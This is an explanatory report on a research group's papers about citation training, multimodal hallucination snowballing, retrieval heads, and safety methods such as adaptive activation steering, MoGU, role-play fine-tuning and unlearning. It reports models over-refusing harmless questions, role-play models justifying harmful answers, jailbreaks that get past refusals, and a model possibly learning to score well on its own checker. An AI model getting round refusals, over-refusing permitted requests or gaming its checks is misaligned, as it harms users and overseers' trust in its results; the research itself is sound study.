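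The 8,000 examples also required a stronger model. In a second paper, *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 produce its own examples. The model answers a question from memory, splits the answer into claims, groups the claims at random, and invents a document containing each group. The program records which claims went into each document, so it can add the correct citations. The claims may be false, so this step trains the model to cite but not to be accurate.

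The model then writes several answers to each question, and the program ranks them by

reward = S × C / R

S is 1 if the cited documents support every statement and 0 otherwise. C is the share of expected claims that the answer covers. R is the answer's probability given only the relevant documents, divided by its probability given all the documents. It should be close to 1 if irrelevant documents have little effect. The best answers become training examples. Answers that are well supported but incomplete, or complete but badly supported, become the worse answers in new pairs.

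After three rounds, citation F1 rose from 23.5 to 80.0 on ambiguous factual questions, from 10.0 to 65.6 on open-ended questions, and from 9.5 to 58.2 on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Without the pairs, the final scores were 57.0, 25.7 and 32.4, so the model learned a lot from its bad answers.

The results are weaker than they look. The reported average gain of 25.13% over rival methods leaves out the strongest rival on the reasoning questions, which scored 43.1. Including it lowers the average gain to about 21%. Training and the final test also used the same program to check whether statements were supported, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that program. Human evaluators still judged more of the model's statements fully supported (76.2%, compared with 68.5% for ChatGPT), but they checked only 30 answers per system and rated ChatGPT's answers very slightly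 more correct.

### Mistakes about pictures

An early error can lead to others in a conversation about a picture too. Suppose a model misdescribes a street to a visually impaired person, who then asks whether it is safe to cross. The model may rely on its own description and give dangerous advice, even if it would have answered correctly without that description. In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how often one error leads to another in this way.

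They built 4,973 test cases from existing questions about photographs. ChatGPT wrote a false description of each photograph that implied a wrong answer. The researchers then put each question to the models twice, once alone and once after a conversation in which the model appeared to have given the false description. Accuracy fell by 31 to 73 percentage points in the 15 open models they tested. Some examples:

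| Model | Question alone, % correct | After false description, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 71.24 | 14.96 |
| CogVLM | 75.17 | 2.63 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.94 | 20.03 |
| GPT-4V | 60.49 | 52.00 |

An unrelated exchange lowered LLaVA's accuracy only to 65.35%, and a true description raised it to 89.28%, so the length of the conversation was not the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4V was much less vulnerable and sometimes corrected the false description. The same effect appeared in a smaller test with models' real mistakes, which might be less misleading than the invented descriptions. On questions that three models could otherwise answer, more than 59% of their answers repeated the earlier error.

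Zhong and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining. Their program computes scores for the next word twice, once with the whole conversation (s_all) and once with only the picture and the current question (s_pic), and combines them:

s = α · s_pic + (1 − α) · s_all

The weight α increases with how much the picture changes the model's prediction, so it is high for questions about the picture and low for questions about the conversation. The method raised LLaVA's accuracy after a false description from 14.96% to 32.84%, still less than half its normal level. It also made models slightly worse at recalling earlier parts of the conversation. One model's accuracy at recalling a number mentioned earlier fell from 96.82% to 90.85%.

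### Retrieval heads

The group's later work includes a 2025 conference paper on faithful multi-step reasoning, listed in DBLP, and a study of retrieval heads. An LLM contains many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights for the words in the input, much as Tang's memory network did for a single sentence. A retrieval head is one that mainly finds relevant information in text supplied to the model and copies it into the output.

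In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), Huang, Feng and colleagues switched off up to 100 retrieval heads in Llama 2 models by setting their attention weights to zero. The more heads they switched off, the more the answers departed from the supplied documents. Switching off other heads at random made no significant difference. The models with retrieval heads switched off made much the same kinds of errors as unmodified models, but more often.

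That made the damaged models a convenient source of realistic bad answers. The researchers trained Llama 2 on good and bad answers together, with one marker before the faithful answers and another before the unfaithful ones. When the trained model is in use, the program computes each possible next word's score after the "faithful" marker (s₊) and after the "unfaithful" one (s₋), and combines them:

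s = 1.2 s₊ − 0.2 s₋

Suppose two words both score 2 after the "faithful" marker, but after the "unfaithful" marker the first scores 1 and the second scores 3. Their combined scores are 2.2 and 1.8. If these are the only two options, the first word's probability rises from 50% to about 60%.

The test set combined five collections of questions, and each question came with documents that contained enough information to answer it. A separate program checked every statement in the answers against the documents. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.35, compared with 72.98 after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.33 for OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 83.77, up from 74.40.

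The small model matches GPT-4o on this measure but is less useful because its answers leave out more. On questions from the internet forum "Explain Like I'm Five", they covered 42.07% of the expected claims, compared with 47.85% after ordinary fine-tuning and 59.04% for GPT-4o. Both citation methods also lost some coverage on open-ended questions from that forum as their citations improved. Part of the gain in all three papers may therefore come from models making fewer claims and therefore fewer mistakes.

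## What has her group done on model safety, and what has she said about it?

In most of its safety papers, Qin's group tries to make models refuse more harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Research on safety alignment has to measure both behaviors, because a model that refuses every request does no harm but is also useless. The group pays particular attention to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

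### Controlling several attributes at once

The group was working on controlling model output before ChatGPT appeared. In *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) set out to generate text with several chosen attributes at once, such as a positive tone, a sports topic and no abusive language. Yuxuan Gu is the first of the six authors and Qin is the last.

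They trained a network to map each sentence to a point in a space where sentences with different attributes lie apart. Earlier methods in effect found the centre of each attribute's points and averaged the centres, which can fail when few sentences have both attributes. In a made-up example on a line, nine sentences about sport lie at 0 and one at 9, while nine positive sentences lie at 10 and one at 9. The centres are 0.9 and 9.9, so their average is 5.4, where there are no sentences, although the two groups overlap at 9.

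Gu and colleagues searched for that place directly. Starting from a point h, their program repeats the step

h ← Σₜ ωₜmₜ / Σₜ ωₜ

where mₜ is the average of the K points nearest to h that have attribute t, and ωₜ is the weight of that attribute. In the example, with K = 1 and equal weights, a search that starts at 5.4 jumps straight to 9. Another small network then converts the final point into a prefix, a set of vectors that goes in front of the text and leads an unchanged language model to write in the desired way.

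Each system generated 1,400 texts, and classifiers judged whether they had the right attributes. The new method averaged 87.4%, compared with 81.4% for the best rival. With K at 5,000, which in effect averages the centres as before, it scored only 75.5%, so most of the improvement came from the search. One rival was better at avoiding abusive language (95.8%, against 90.7% for the new method), and this test was easy because the prompts didn't invite abuse. *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) pointed out that the method also can't follow free-form instructions, such as a demand for a particular word.

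### Activation steering

Gu's method controls a model through a prefix and a separately trained space. Activation steering, which other researchers developed, works on the model's own activations while it runs:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is an activation at one layer of the network, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and λ sets how much of v is added. To find a direction for refusal, researchers can average the activations for requests the model refuses and subtract the average for requests it answers. Adding this direction makes refusal more likely. But if λ is the same for every input, a value large enough to stop jailbreaks can also make the model refuse harmless questions.

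Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, made the strength depend on the input. Weixiang Zhao shares first place with Jiahe Guo, and Qin is ninth of eleven authors. Their formula has two pushes:

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

The refusal direction vᵣ is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, minus the average μ for harmful requests that it answered. To set λᵣ, the program measures how far the input already lies along this direction:

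pᵣ = (h − μ) · vᵣ

λᵣ = wᵣpᵣ + bᵣ

The researchers found w and b by trying different strengths on harmful requests the model had answered and recording which strength made it refuse. Inputs further from refusal generally need a higher strength.

Harmless requests can also lie far from refusal, so this rule alone would push them toward refusal too. To prevent this, the researchers found a direction for harmlessness by comparing harmless and harmful requests that the model had answered. The further an input lies in that direction, the larger λ꜀ becomes, which strengthens the push λ꜀v꜀ against refusal. By the paper's formula, v꜀ is a multiple of vᵣ, so both pushes act along the same line, and the harmlessness direction mainly determines how strongly to push against refusal. On Llama 3.1, the average strengths for refusal and compliance were 0.22 and 0.03 on one set of jailbreaks, and 0.08 and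 0.32 on harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous.

The team tested three open models on seven kinds of jailbreak and on harmless questions containing alarming words, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. A score of 50 in the last column means the replies to ordinary instructions were as good as the original model's.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused, % | Harmless questions answered, % | Quality of ordinary replies |
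|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 38.14 | 94.40 | 50.00 |
| With AdaSteer | 91.86 | 97.85 | 50.01 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 41.43 | 95.00 | 50.00 |
| With AdaSteer | 91.71 | 91.10 | 48.36 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 30.29 | 86.25 | 50.00 |
| With AdaSteer | 85.86 | 92.80 | 48.28 |

(The seven scores for unmodified Llama average 44.57, not the paper's 38.14, but the improvement is large either way.) With the best rival defences, the three models refused 79.86%, 69.57% and 79.00% of the jailbreaks. Qwen's improvement came with more refusals of harmless questions. Without the push towards compliance, Llama answered only 74.35% of the harmless questions, so that part of the method matters.

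The exact form of that push matters less. On Gemma, the researchers also tried replacing v꜀ with the reverse of the refusal direction. This version refused more jailbreaks (91.43%) and answered more harmless questions (96.60%), but the quality of ordinary replies fell to 46.00. The tests used existing jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the method would work against one designed to defeat it. The largest model the team tested had 14 billion parameters.

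### Side effects of steering

Research from 2026 gives reasons for caution about steering in general. Directions in a model's activations are not independent, so a push meant to change one behaviour can disturb others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define this damage as

E[(f · (x − h))²]

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one and f is the direction of some unrelated feature. The expression averages, over all such features, the square of the unintended change. On Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, more damage of this kind went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks they tried, with correlations stronger than −0.9. On Gemma 2, simple steering that succeeded 30–40% of the time lowered performance on unrelated tasks by 10–20%.

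*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making a model express a chosen concept, using two sizes of Gemma 2. Four of these were prompting or fine-tuning methods, included for comparison. The study also measured the methods' side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a good written prompt without causing more side effects. Side effects generally increased with stronger steering and tended to be larger when prompts were in languages other than English.

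AdaSteer was not among the 23 methods, and expressing a concept is a different task from refusing a jailbreak. Prompts may also be a weaker defence than these results suggest, since jailbreaks are often designed to override written instructions. Still, Zhao and colleagues compared AdaSteer only with other steering methods and with methods that change how the program picks words, not with a plain safety instruction. Their main results also don't cover mathematics or factual knowledge, so the full harm to the program's performance is unknown. AdaSteer's variable strength should limit that harm, because harmless inputs get a smaller net push towards refusal.

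### Mixing a compliant and a cautious model

The group had already tried varying a defence with the input a year earlier, by training extra weights. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MoGU*, made two variants of the same model, one that agrees to everything and one that refuses everything. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, with Sendong Zhao as second author and Qin as last. At each layer, a small router, like the one in the group's work on emotion, mixes the outputs of the two variants:

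o = w_g o_g + w_u o_u

The subscripts g and u stand for the "glad" and "unwilling" variants. Training pushes w_g towards 1 and w_u towards 0 for harmless requests, and the reverse for harmful ones. The training data contained only 300 requests of each kind and no jailbreaks. In use, the mixture produces only the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply, and the original model writes the rest. This saves time, but it relies on the opening to determine whether the whole reply is a refusal.

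The table compares MoGU with two other defences. One puts examples of safe behaviour in the prompt, and the other makes the model more likely to use words of refusal. GPT-4 rated the quality of replies to harmless requests from 1 to 5.

| Model and defence | Jailbreaks that succeeded, % | Harmless requests met with refusal phrases, % | Quality of harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no defence | 2.80 | 14.00 | 3.87 |
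| Llama 2, safe examples | 0.00 | 92.25 | 2.17 |
| Llama 2, MoGU | 0.50 | 16.50 | 3.87 |
| Vicuna, no defence | 46.60 | 3.63 | 3.89 |
| Vicuna, likelier refusal words | 16.00 | 39.50 | 2.29 |
| Vicuna, MoGU | 3.20 | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Falcon, no defence | 70.60 | 3.13 | 3.03 |
| Falcon, safe examples | 2.40 | 16.88 | 2.77 |
| Falcon, MoGU | 11.00 | 4.88 | 3.02 |

MoGU had the best balance on Vicuna, though with some loss of quality. Llama 2 had little room for improvement. The choice is less obvious on Falcon, because safe examples in the prompt stopped more jailbreaks but moderately reduced usefulness. With MoGU, Falcon still gave unsafe replies to 17.5% of one set of plain harmful requests, down from 23.5%.

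The success rates are rough, since the program counted any reply without a phrase from a fixed list as a successful jailbreak. However, harm ratings by GPT-4 also showed an improvement. For Vicuna, they fell from 4.67 to 1.25 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). A successor, *MoGU V2* (2025), builds the router into the model more efficiently.

### Models that play characters

Defences added to a finished model address only part of the problem, because later fine-tuning can weaken its existing safety. *Mitigating Fine-tuning Risks in LLMs via Safety-Aware Probing Optimization* notes that this can happen even when the new training data are harmless. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in models trained to play characters. In one example, a model playing Po, the hero of the film *Kung Fu Panda*, used his jokey manner to justify a harmful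 answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 separately for 95 characters. On average, its refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The rate varied widely by character. It was 23.5% for Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, 44.7% for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and 88.9% for the physicist Stephen Hawking.

To limit the loss, Zhao and colleagues looked for training examples that might make a particular character unsafe. They used system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to create a version playing the character and another with unsafe instructions added. For each example, with request x and reply y, they computed

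s_role = log [π_role(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Each π is the probability that a version of the model assigns to the reply, and π₀ is the original model's probability. If s_unsafe is larger than s_role, the program flags the example. It flagged 40% of the examples for Krueger and 20% for Hawking. The model still learns from the flagged examples, but training adds a penalty when its predictions on them move away from the original model's.

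These are averages over ten characters:

| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused, % | Jailbreaks refused, % | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Original | 95.06 | 78.80 | 21.50 |
| Llama 3 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.97 | 46.10 | 26.62 |
| Llama 3 | With the penalty | 87.08 | 62.48 | 26.91 |
| Qwen2.5 | Original | 94.31 | 45.60 | 18.84 |
| Qwen2.5 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.31 | 47.34 | 26.44 |
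| Qwen2.5 | With the penalty | 91.98 | 54.54 | 26.33 |
| Gemma 2 | Original | 98.10 | 30.40 | 19.91 |
| Gemma 2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.44 | 35.94 | 28.58 |
| Gemma 2 | With the penalty | 95.15 | 39.46 | 28.69 |

The penalty recovered well over half of the lost refusals of plain harmful requests, with almost no effect on role-play. The penalty contributed more than the careful choice of examples. When the researchers applied it to randomly chosen examples, Llama's refusal rate still rose from 72.97% to 82.86%, about 70% of the full improvement.

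Qwen and Gemma refused more jailbreaks after ordinary fine-tuning than before it. The researchers suspect that role-play training had made them worse at understanding requests disguised as code or ciphers. If so, the increase in refusals reflects a loss of capability rather than better judgement.

Zhao and colleagues open the study with a newspaper report about a 14-year-old boy who became obsessed with an AI character before his suicide, and add that no definitive evidence links the two. Their experiments measure whether a model refuses harmful instructions, not how a long attachment to a character affects a vulnerable person.

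### Unlearning

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, tested seven machine unlearning methods on three open models. Unlearning seems to be a more thorough remedy than teaching a model to refuse, since a model can't reveal information it no longer contains. The paper is in the February 2026 issue of *Frontiers of Computer Science*, and Harbin Institute of Technology lists it on Qin's profile. She is seventh of eight authors, just before Wanxiang Che.

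The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It changes the weights so that harmful replies become less likely. Another method first trains a copy of the model on harmful material, to find out how the weights change, and then subtracts that change from the original:

θ_new = θ − θ_f

Here θ stands for the original weights and θ_f for the change.

Earlier tests had accepted a blank or nonsensical reply to a harmful request as a success. Zhao and colleagues counted only clear refusals. They also tested whether the models still answered harmless questions and kept their general abilities, using 18 datasets in all. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

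| Method | Harmful requests refused, % | Jailbreaks that succeeded, % | Harmless questions refused, % | Conversation score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.08 | 53.28 | 8.00 | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | 1.25 | 98.67 | 2.65 |
| Negative preference optimization (a gentler version) | 99.42 | 39.32 | 54.80 | 4.07 |
| Subtracting the harmful change | 99.97 | 25.64 | 46.00 | 4.17 |
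| RMU (alters activations, with a penalty to protect other abilities) | 79.04 | 52.61 | 8.00 | 5.06 |

Gradient ascent stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused many harmless questions too. It refused almost all of those in the set shown here, which resemble dangerous questions, and 56.33% of those in a second set. RMU preserved the model's usefulness but hardly improved its safety. No method improved safety without serious losses elsewhere. The methods brought no comparable gain in safety on the other two models, Mistral and Vicuna.

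The models probably hadn't forgotten much. They refused harmful requests even though the training data contained no refusals. When the researchers plotted the activations, they found that gradient ascent had moved both harmful and harmless requests into the region where Llama 2 already refused. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little. This evidence fits a simpler explanation, that the methods mostly made the model refuse more, although Zhao and colleagues sometimes describe the methods as erasing harmful knowledge.

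That would also explain why the methods worked best on Llama 2, the only one of the three that developers had trained on people's preferences between replies. The results don't rule out better unlearning, because the material meant to protect the models' other abilities didn't include harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers suggest adding such questions in future. DBLP lists other unlearning papers by the group, on removing personal information and what a model knows about a particular entity.

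### Qin's own statements

These papers are poor evidence of what Qin thinks about AI risk. They have between six and eleven authors, and any remarks on ethics are joint statements. Gu and colleagues, for instance, acknowledged in 2022 that people could use text generation to produce fake or offensive material. In 2025, Zhao and the other AdaSteer researchers wrote that "no security measure is absolute".

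Neither her HIT profile nor the papers quote her individually on hallucination, safety, AI risk or regulation. She may have discussed these subjects in lectures, interviews or society meetings, which these sources don't cover.
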